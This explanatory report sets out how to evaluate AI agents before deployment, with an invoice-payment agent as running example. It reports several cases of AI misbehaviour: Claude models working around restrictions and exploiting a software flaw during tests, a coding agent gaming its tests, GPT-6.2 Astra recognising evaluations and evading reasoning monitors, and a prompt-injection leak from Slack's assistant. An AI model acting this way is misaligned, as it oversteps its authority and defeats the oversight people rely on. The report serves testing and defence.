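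The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can discard bad attempts, such as drafting a report. It is misleading for payments, because a correct second attempt does not recover money the first one sent wrongly.

| Model, from Li and colleagues | Average success in one run | Tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
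| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by about nine points in success rate on single runs and by 30 points in the share of tasks that succeed every time. If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665^20). It did so on nearly half, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this concentration with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The standard error above implies a value of about 0.8 for Opus 5.

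### Cases that fail together

Different invoices can also be less independent than they look. Ten invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, a currency and an entry in the supplier records, so a fault that affects one may affect all ten.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of cases in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases. With 300 invoices from 30 suppliers and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective number is about 158. A test with no failures would then bound the failure rate at about 1.9%. To bring that bound below 1%, the evaluator would need about 570 invoices from 57 suppliers, or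 one invoice from each of 299 suppliers.

The correction is approximate. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so the evaluator has to take it from earlier tests or assume a value. Choosing many suppliers with few invoices each makes the result depend less on that assumption.

The mix of cases matters as much as their number. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which favours difficult cases, from acceptance testing, which estimates how well the system will perform in actual use. The number of faults found is a poor guide to the failure rate. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

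The evaluator can still test difficult invoices more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 5% of invoices are in a foreign currency, and the agent fails on none of 300 ordinary invoices and six of 300 foreign ones. Pooling the results gives a failure rate of 1%. Weighting each group by its share of the real work gives 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. The upper bound is much higher than this best estimate, because finding no failures in 300 ordinary invoices is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1% on them.

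The weights can also be wrong. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. The company should therefore take its weights from recent invoice records and note the period they cover.

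### Failures too rare to measure

Some failures are unacceptable even at rates far below what a test can measure. If the agent sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger on one invoice in 100,000, it would do so about once a year. Showing that the rate is lower than this would take about 300,000 cases without this failure, nearly three years of the company's invoices. For a limit of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives a requirement of about three billion runs.

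Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely, such as hostile text, corrupted memory and broken tools. This finds weaknesses much faster than testing on random invoices. But to turn the results into a weekly failure rate, the evaluator has to know how often those conditions occur, and for attacks nobody knows this in advance.

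Testing a safeguard separately helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the agent never tries to send bank details to the wrong address in 299 ordinary cases, and an email filter stops all 60 attempts that the evaluator forces. The first test bounds attempts at 1% of invoices, and the second bounds the filter's failures at 4.9% of attempts. Multiplying the bounds gives about 0.05% of invoices, or one leak a week. The true rate may well be zero, but these tests can't rule out a rate far above one a year.

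A fixed rule that people can check by reading the code provides stronger evidence. For example, the email server could refuse to send bank details to any address that isn't in that supplier's record. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that no further samples are necessary if a proof covers all cases except a group rarer than the permitted failure rate. That can work for a short piece of ordinary code, but nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a language model will respond to every possible invoice.

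Srivastava also asks for at least one stress scenario for each severe consequence. The organisation describes a bad but plausible event, without assigning it a probability, and checks whether it could withstand the loss. For the invoice company, the event might be a fraudster planting the same instruction in hundreds of invoices over a weekend. If the company could not afford the loss, it could cap the agent's total daily payments. Where the evidence is too thin for a rate, Srivastava wants the rate recorded as unknown, because a reader may take a blank for zero.

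### Errors made by graders

All these calculations assume that the evaluator can tell a failure from a success. But a script or another language model often grades the runs, and both make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full customer-service benchmark with the 26 tasks that reviewers had found free of errors. Agents scored better on the clean tasks, and their stated confidence also looked more accurate. The full set's faulty answer key had marked some agents wrong when they were confident and right.

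Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for a grader's errors. They measure two rates on cases that people have also checked: the share of real failures that the grader flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of correct results that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR). If the agent's real failure rate is *p*, the grader will on average flag this share of cases:

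flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

If a grader flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones, an agent with a 1% failure rate would have 2.88% of its payments flagged, and a perfect agent would have 2% flagged. Most of the first agent's flags would be false alarms, and so would all of the perfect agent's.

The test also has to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose people have checked 50 wrong payments and 450 correct ones to measure the two rates, and the grader then marks 5,000 new invoices. Under the method of Feng, Shen and colleagues, the agent passes at 95% confidence only if the grader flags fewer than about 1.7% of them. Even a perfect agent would usually fail, because false alarms alone come to about 2%. Nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 450 correct payments. The researchers illustrate their method with a failure limit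 of 25%, where a 2% false-alarm rate matters much less.

For rare failures, a person should therefore check every flagged case. At a 1% failure rate, the grader would flag about 144 of the 5,000 invoices, which an accountant could review in a few days. This review removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the grader misses. If a grader detects only 60% of wrong payments, 299 invoices without a confirmed failure bound the true rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%, and the evaluator would need about 500 invoices to reach the 1% bound. The evaluator can estimate how many failures the grader misses by planting known errors, provided they resemble real ones.

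A second language model is a weak check on the first. Zhao notes that model graders can favour longer answers or their own output, and that agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share. Wherever possible, the evaluator should instead compare records with the correct results. Li and colleagues check the final state of the database on all 507 tasks and add rubrics for the agent's last message on only 30. A script can compare the invoice agent's payments with the correct payee and amount, so that a model grades only matters such as whether a rejection email explains the reason. The script needs a correct answer for each invoice, and an accountant should check a sample of these answers before the test begins.

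## Running the tests in an environment like the real one

Once the claims and the number of cases are fixed, the evaluator can run the tests, usually in a copy of the company's systems where the invoice agent can look up orders and send payments without moving real money. The results apply to the live agent only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original, so the evaluator has to examine the copy as well as the agent.

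### Six kinds of test

It makes sense to test the agent on ordinary work first. If it gets normal invoices wrong, the builder has to fix it before anyone spends a week testing it on hostile ones.

| Kind of case | Example for the invoice agent | What the evaluator records | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A random sample of last quarter's invoices | Payee, amount, number of payments, all tool calls | A wrong or repeated payment |
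| Known hard cases | A partial delivery, or two suppliers with nearly the same name | The same, and the reason for any handover to the clerk | A wrong payment, or a guess where the records don't settle the answer |
| Tool errors and outages | The server makes a payment but its reply gets lost | Every retry, and the server's own list of payments | A second payment, or a report that contradicts the server's list |
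| Conflicting instructions | The prompt says to pay by the due date, and a note on the order says to hold payment | Which instruction the agent followed, and whom it told | A breach of the company's written order of priority |
| Hostile text | An invoice with an instruction addressed to the agent | Every lookup, payment and email after the agent reads the text | Any change in whom the agent pays or emails, or in what it discloses |
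| Attempts to exceed authority | An invoice that is easier to settle by opening a staff record | Attempted and completed actions, and requests for approval | Any step outside the task without approval |

Ordinary cases should come straight from the company's records, including the blurred scans and half-finished orders. Leaving those out would make the sample easier than the real work. The evaluator also has to remove the payment records for these invoices, because they contain the answers.

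The best sources of hard cases are the company's log of past errors and the people who now pay its invoices. In tests by researchers at Princeton, incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation, even among the newest models. Invoices with discounts, credit notes and part payments should therefore make up a large share of the hard cases.

Builders often neglect to test how agents handle tool failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience, privacy or compliance with policy, and most of those were about security. Few agent frameworks let a tester make a tool fail on purpose, so the evaluator may need to put a small program between the agent and its tools to delay, drop or alter replies. Dropped replies are worth testing first,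 because an agent that receives no confirmation of a payment can make it again.

An agent's response to conflicting instructions is hard to grade if the company has never decided which instruction takes priority. Preparing the test includes writing down the order of priority. When that order doesn't resolve a conflict, the agent passes if it asks the clerk.

*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends testing how an agent handles hostile text by using a harmless version of the attack. The evaluator puts a benign instruction in one document and an invented secret in another that only the test user may read, then gives the agent a task that is likely to bring up both documents. The agent fails if the secret appears in any answer, link, tool call or other output that leaves its authorised scope. A written refusal is not enough to pass, because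 an agent can say it will ignore the instruction and still include the secret in an email.

This risk exists in commercial products. Kota describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which text from a public Slack channel could cause Slack's AI assistant to put a user's private information in a link. Slack issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Passing such a test shows only that the agent resisted the kinds of text the evaluator tried, and a fraudster can try others. So the company still needs the payment limit and email restrictions, however well the agent does.

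To test whether an agent stays within its authority, Kota would give it one narrow task and include invented records that it can open but has no permission to use for that task. The evaluator then adds ambiguous instructions, misleading file names and a request that tempts the agent to exceed its permission. The agent passes if it asks before going further. If it tries to go further and a safeguard stops it, the evaluator should record the attempt as evidence about the model and the block as evidence about the safeguard.

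### Judging the route as well as the result

Suppose the supplier database also holds staff bank details, because the company uses it to pay expense claims. An invoice for 640 euros arrives from a consultant with no order number. The agent searches the staff records, finds that the consultant used to be an employee, and pays the right person the right amount. A script that compares payments with the correct answers would mark this run as a success. But the trajectory shows that the agent read private records without permission, and it may do so again on the next invoice.

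Huo and colleagues argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, where each step contains the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took, and the environment's response. A run that repairs a software fault often has more than 40 steps, and a misunderstanding in the first can cause an error that appears only in the last. The final answer shows the builder that something went wrong but gives little help in finding where.

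Developers often read trajectories when they look for a fault, but they seldom turn what they learn into automatic checks, according to Huo and colleagues. For the invoice agent, a script could check every run for the following:

- a lookup of the same supplier before each payment
- no search of staff records
- no more than one payment request per invoice, unless the server confirmed that the first had failed
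- a final message that agrees with the server's list of payments

Such checks can also be too strict. The agent can look up either the order or the supplier first, so a script that requires one exact sequence would fail good runs. Requiring a particular step is justified when that step protects against harm, as the supplier lookup does.

Large numbers of records are difficult to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for security tests in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems. The first search relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged.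 The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The invoice company can do the same on a small scale, with a script that checks every trajectory for addresses outside the allowed list and for the four faults above, and a person who reads the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

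### How test and production differ

Some differences between the two environments make the agent look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

| Feature | Common in tests | Common in production | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tidy records that stay the same during a run | Duplicates, old entries, and changes while the agent works | Flatters the agent |
| Permissions | A test account with its own rights | Rights that have built up over years | Extra rights in the test make tasks easier but give more chances to overstep; missing rights hide overstepping |
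| Load | One invoice at a time | A rush at the end of the month | Hides slow replies and mix-ups between runs |
| Time limits | Whatever the tester chose | Payment deadlines and the servers' own limits | Long limits flatter a slow agent; short ones fail runs that would have finished |
| Users | A model that plays the clerk and replies at once | A clerk who replies the next day, or unclearly | Usually flatters the agent |
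| Tools | Always available and correct | Timeouts, lost replies and new data formats | Flatters the agent and gives no evidence about recovery |
| Other people | Nobody attacks or defends | Fraudsters who adapt, and staff who notice odd behaviour | Could go either way |

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an extreme case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the new version calculated each expected answer instead of retrieving it from storage. Lorica identifies two separate faults. Nobody had written down that the database must store what users give it, and the test used predictable values that real users would not. Correcting either fault might have left the other in place.

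An invoice test can have the same weakness. If a tester generates 500 invoices from a template in which the correct supplier is always the first search result, an agent that always picks the first result scores 100%. Testing with real invoices avoids this problem.

Missing defenders matter most in security tests. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A model that breaks into such a network might be caught early in a real one, so the test can overstate the danger. The invoice agent's test leaves out colleagues who would notice an odd payment. This is reasonable, because the company wants to know what the agent does before anyone intervenes.

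Huo and colleagues point out that a useful stand-in for a real tool must reproduce both the tool's output and the effect of its description on the agent's reasoning. If the test version of the supplier lookup has a shorter description than the live one, the agent may use it differently. The manifest already contains a hash of the tool descriptions, so this difference is easy to detect.

The company can easily remove some differences between the test and real environments, for example by using copies of real records instead of invented ones and by running several hundred invoices at once. It can only estimate the effect of others, such as how a tired clerk words a reply. The evaluator should list these remaining differences next to the results so the approver knows which conditions nobody tested.

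### Checking the environment before scoring the agent

An agent may fail a run because the test is faulty. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for finding such faults before any agent runs, in tests where the facts change while the agent works, such as when an appointment moves to another clinic. Its four questions are easy to adapt to an invoice test in which a supplier's bank account changes between the agent's lookup and its payment.

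- *Did the change happen as planned?* The account must change once, after the agent has seen the old number, and nothing else may change. If it changes too early, the agent never had outdated information.
- *Did the agent receive what it was supposed to see?* A log entry showing that the server sent a page does not prove that the page reached the model.
- *Can the task still be solved?* A script that follows a correct route must succeed, and a deliberately careless script must fail.
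- *Does the grader work?* It has to accept good records and reject damaged ones.

Each check ends in a pass, a violation or an error in the check itself. An error blocks the test from use, so nobody can mistake a check that never ran for a pass. After each run, the framework determines whether the run was valid, then whether the agent succeeded. A run may be replaced, within limits set beforehand, if the model's supplier had an outage, but a run in which the agent used up its permitted number of actions counts as a failure.

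The experiments show that what an agent sees when it makes a decision can greatly affect whether it succeeds. In the clinic task, Claude Opus 5 booked an appointment after the location had changed without notice. It succeeded on none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, on 2 when the page had a reminder to check and a link to the source, and on 15 when the page showed the new location.

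In a second task, agents approved insurance claims after the policy limit had changed. Opus 5 succeeded on all ten without help. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on one without help and on nine when the approval page showed the current policy again. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from none to five with the same help, but that difference could be chance. Opus 5 may have done better on this task than on the clinic task partly because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no such phrase.

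For the invoice agent, this suggests that the harness should show the supplier's current account number just before payment. Telling the agent in its prompt to double-check might achieve little. An evaluator who had tested only with records that never changed would have had no reason to look for the problem.

Kadu and colleagues also tested their own grading by damaging the records of finished runs. In one set of 26 damaged records, the framework accepted none as clean. In a harder set produced by an outside generator, it caught 25 of 39, while simple log checks caught 4. The experiments covered two tasks in one artificial workplace, with one run per task and condition, and the same team wrote both the grader and the program that rechecked it. The four questions are still a good checklist, and a company can ask them without adopting the framework.

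### Two environments that went wrong

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had given the network stronger security than its earlier ones and had not deliberately left a way in. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and no security team was watching the network.

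GPT-6.2 Astra still did remarkably well, succeeding in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. But the error makes it harder to tell how the models would have done from the intended starting point. If every model had the same extra access, the error affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less than it affects the success rate itself. An invoice test could go wrong in the same way if the test account had administrator rights by mistake. The agent might then correct a faulty supplier record itself and pay the invoice, whereas the live agent would have to ask for help.

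The second case concerns harm to people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
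- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. In two of the four kinds of case, a model meets a restriction and finds a way around it. The authority tests are meant to detect this behaviour, which can occur without anyone planting a hostile instruction.

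Both mistakes and deliberate choices can connect a test to the outside world. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

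During a test, the invoice agent is most likely to affect the outside world through its email tool. If the evaluator copies real supplier records and forgets to redirect email, a test of 500 invoices could send hundreds of false rejections to real suppliers. Before the first run, someone should try to send an email and a payment from the test system and confirm that neither leaves it. Passwords and keys for the test should not work on live systems. Isolation can make the test less realistic, because the agent then needs a stand-in for the outside tax register, and the stand-in may be more reliable than the register.

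### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken the assumption that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards, though they don't show how often recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

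Hiding the signs is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline.

The bias can go in either direction. A model that suspects a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would at work, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may take liberties it would avoid if it thought real people could suffer. The misconfigured security tests are a warning about the second bias, because their instructions described a simulation but the systems were real.

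An evaluator can remove the obvious clues from an invoice test, such as suppliers called "Test Company 1", round amounts, empty mailboxes and dates from two years ago. The evaluator can also run the same invoices with and without these clues. If the agent breaks more rules in one version, the evaluator has found a problem. If there is no difference, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests. Adding more test cases doesn't solve this, because a confidence bound accounts for sampling error but assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. The remedy is to limit what the agent can do and to keep monitoring it once it is live.

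### How often agents fail after passing

The technology news site VentureBeat has asked companies several times in 2026 whether an AI feature failed after passing their own tests. The answers suggest that such failures are common, but they vary too much to give a rate.

| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| June | 157 respondents at companies with at least 100 employees | 50% had a failure that affected customers after the feature passed internal tests; about a quarter had more than one |
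| August | 140 respondents; the finding covers those whose companies test before release | 61% had at least one such failure in the previous 12 months |
| October | Respondents whose companies test before release | 42% said failures had slipped past testing, and about half of those failures reached customers |

The June figures come from *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, the August figures from Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), and the October figures from Kota. Kota writes that the surveys repeatedly put the share at roughly 42% to 52%, but the August result is well outside that range.

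The October figure is lower than the August one, and the gap is wider than it appears because the August question counted only failures that affected customers. If about half of the companies in the October figure had failures that reached customers, the comparable share is about 21%. Companies are unlikely to have improved that much in two months. Differences in respondents and wording are more plausible explanations. Plumb notes that VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part.

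The questions also cover any AI agent or language-model feature, so a company with 50 agents and one failure counts the same as a company whose only agent failed. The surveys don't compare these companies with similar ones that skip testing, so they can't show how many failures the tests prevented. They do support the conclusion that passing internal tests has often not been enough to prevent failures after release, and that a company should plan for them.

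Some companies seem to have become more cautious. In August, 56% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents said they allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, compared with 75% in July. The same warning about separate groups applies, though the share also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

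### A limited trial with real work

A trial in production lets the agent do part of its real job under tighter limits than the final ones. It exposes the agent to conditions that the evaluator could not copy or did not think of. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre give a similar reason for trying advanced models in the government's own cyber defence: evaluation in synthetic environments offers only a limited understanding.

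The invoice company could begin with a shadow run, in which the agent receives each day's real invoices and proposes payments while staff pay the invoices as before. Two weeks would give 4,000 comparisons with no risk of the agent making a wrong payment. When the agent and staff disagree, an accountant has to find out which was right, since staff make mistakes too. The agent makes no payments during a shadow run, so the run can't show how it handles the results of its own actions, such as a payment that bounces.

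The next stage could let the agent pay a random tenth of the invoices under 200 euros, up to 40 a day, while an accountant checks every payment by the evening. If all 40 were wrong, the company would have sent out at most 8,000 euros before anyone noticed. Twenty working days at 40 payments a day, without a wrong one, would give 800 clean cases. If the cases were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.4% at 95% confidence. That figure would apply to small invoices in that month and would give little assurance about a 900-euro invoice or the rush at the end of the financial year.

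A trial is acceptable when the earlier tests already support the claims, the company can bear and mostly reverse the worst loss, and someone checks the results quickly and can stop the agent. It needs its own sign-off, with a narrower scope and an early end date, because real suppliers are involved from the first payment. A trial is a poor way to discover irreversible harm. The agent could pay small invoices during the trial but leave its emails as drafts for the clerk to send, which would give the clerk a chance to catch a leak of bank details.

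## Testing human review and other safeguards

The harm from the invoice agent's mistakes depends on its safeguards, such as the server's payment limit, the email filter and the clerk's approval. An evaluator can count a safeguard in the agent's favour only after testing it in the configuration that will run, because a single setting can make it useless.

Claude Code, for example, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and users can write rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written such rules, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules allowed any Python command. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, the permission system no longer stopped much for the users who had these rules.

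### Four levels of assurance

Srivastava grades safeguards, which he calls controls, on a ladder of four levels. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Requirement | Payment limit | Clerk's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists and someone has recorded it | The limit is in the server's settings | A written procedure names the clerk |
| Designed | A review finds that the control works outside the model, leaves no way around it and fails safely | The server refuses payments when its own check is down | No payment leaves until the clerk has seen the order and approved |
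| Observed | Tests under difficult conditions meet thresholds fixed beforehand | The server refuses every forced payment above the limit, including split ones | The clerk catches enough planted errors on a busy day |
| Verified | An independent party has verified the test evidence | Internal audit confirms the server tests | Internal audit confirms the clerk tests |

A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed", and one that only the building team has tested can't be rated higher than "observed". Where harm could be severe or irreversible, Srivastava requires at least "observed" and expects "verified". Nobody has shown that the scale improves decisions, but it guards against the common mistake of relying on a control because it appears in a design document.

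Difficult test conditions include forced failures, hostile inputs, partial outages, heavy load and monitoring breakdowns. To test the payment limit, the evaluator could send a 3,000-euro payment directly to the server, without waiting for the model to attempt one, and repeat the test during the month-end rush.

An evaluator can measure how much a control helps by running the same cases with it on and off. In an invented example from Srivastava, harm follows 12 of 40 failures (30%) without the control and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, so the control seems to prevent 96% of the harm. But the data are also consistent with rates of 16.6% without it and 6.8% with it, in which case it would prevent only 59%, the more cautious figure that Srivastava uses.

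The effect of a control can also depend on the model. In a comparison that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review switched on. Against recent Claude models in Claude Code, 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's automated check and none succeeded with it. So few attempts succeeded without the check that the test could show little about its effect. OpenAI has since updated its review feature.

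### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often use two safeguards in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. If their failure rates are *p* and *q*, the rate at which both fail lies between these limits:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ rate at which both fail ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

If two safeguards have failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the rate at which both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. It equals the product of the two rates, 0.02, only if the failures are independent. If it is 0.1, the second safeguard misses everything the first misses and so adds no protection.

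Srivastava therefore uses the whole range unless there is evidence that the controls fail independently. Controls that share code, data, suppliers or passwords are likely to fail together. Suppose a script compares the account number on each payment with the supplier record, and a clerk then checks it against the same record. If a fraudster has changed the record, the payment will pass both checks.

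An experiment by Anthropic shows that a second safeguard can add little. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check refused 937 of the same commands (89%).

The automated check missed 116 commands. The testers refused only 6 of those, about one in twenty, so 110 would have got past both. If the testers and the check had failed independently, about 100 would have got past both. The maximum possible was 116.

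### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Since reviewers have limited time, it helps to send them the cases that the agent is most likely to get wrong. In READY, Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI do this with a cut-off on the agent's stated confidence. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's success rate on those cases, and *h* is the success rate of review on the others.

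Chatrath and colleagues used a random half of their 750 clinical audit cases to choose the cut-off that needed the least review while reaching the target plus a safety margin of 5 points. On the 375 held-out cases, the lower 95% confidence bound on *R* had to reach only the target. Because the reviewer comes in only after the agent has finished, the evaluator can test every cut-off on the same saved runs. If a reviewer can correct the agent midway, the correction may change what the agent does next, so the evaluator has to run the agent again for each review rule.

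The table shows results for a target of 76%, assuming *h* is 90%. Accuracy alone comes from the tuning half, and the other figures come from the held-out half. The last column gives the lowest *h* at which the agent would still qualify.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated *R* | Lower bound | Lowest *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
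| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.1% | 32.5% | 84.2% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 37.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 71.7% | 38.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
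| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.4% | 38.7% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 44.0% | 83.9% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 49.1% | 85.0% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
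| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to a person, which saves no work.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a worse guide to its errors. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 agents, this measure was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a company can't infer it from an accuracy leaderboard.

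GLM-5.2 was as accurate as the best agents and needed little review, but its lower bound fell short of the target. Better reviewers could not have raised the bound enough, because they saw only 10.9% of the cases. A margin of 7.5 points would have let GLM-5.2 qualify, but it would also have sent 32.0% of cases to review.

The margin matters because the cut-off that looks best on the tuning cases does so partly by luck. Across 31 targets, 46% of the cut-offs met their target without a margin and 95% did with one. The 95% includes cut-offs that send every case to review, which automatically meet any target no higher than the assumed *h*.

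Agents differ in how much human review they need partly because some state their confidence in coarser steps than others. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed human review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its coarse confidence levels left it with a cut-off far stricter than the target required. A company comparing two agents should therefore compare them at several targets.

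### Weak points in the READY results

The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases that the agents passed on. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend heavily on that figure. At 80%, nine of the 16 agents could meet the 76% target only by sending every case to review. Sonnet 5 would need to send 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 68.8%. Reviewers' true accuracy might also change with the cut-off, since the cases that agents are least sure of may be hard for people too.

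The answer key is also not fully independent of the agents that READY tested. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI agents set the correct verdicts, using detailed criteria written by clinicians. All three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases, and a two-to-one majority decided another 183. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three differed, although a clinical board also checked a sample. Two of the three agents were among the 16 that READY tested, and one of those two, GPT-5.5, needed the least review of any agent that qualified. The researchers also chose the cases to include many unclear ones, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital's ordinary mix.

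The published lower bounds don't account for how the share of reviewed cases varies from sample to sample. The main description of READY requires the bound to allow for this variation, but the appendix that explains the published figures treats the share as fixed. A rough calculation suggests that this made little difference. GPT-5.6-Luna, which qualified most narrowly, would still qualify, though the gap between its estimate and its lower bound would grow by about 3%, from 3.2 points to 3.3. The effect would be larger if reviewed and unreviewed cases had very different success rates.

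Stricter grading changes the results more. When the researchers also failed correct verdicts that the agent had reached through a forbidden shortcut, average review across all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The paper's text describes GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 as undeployable under this grading, but its results table shows both qualifying, with 46.9% and 41.6% review. The difference in review between the two agents shrinks from 9.6 points to 5.3.

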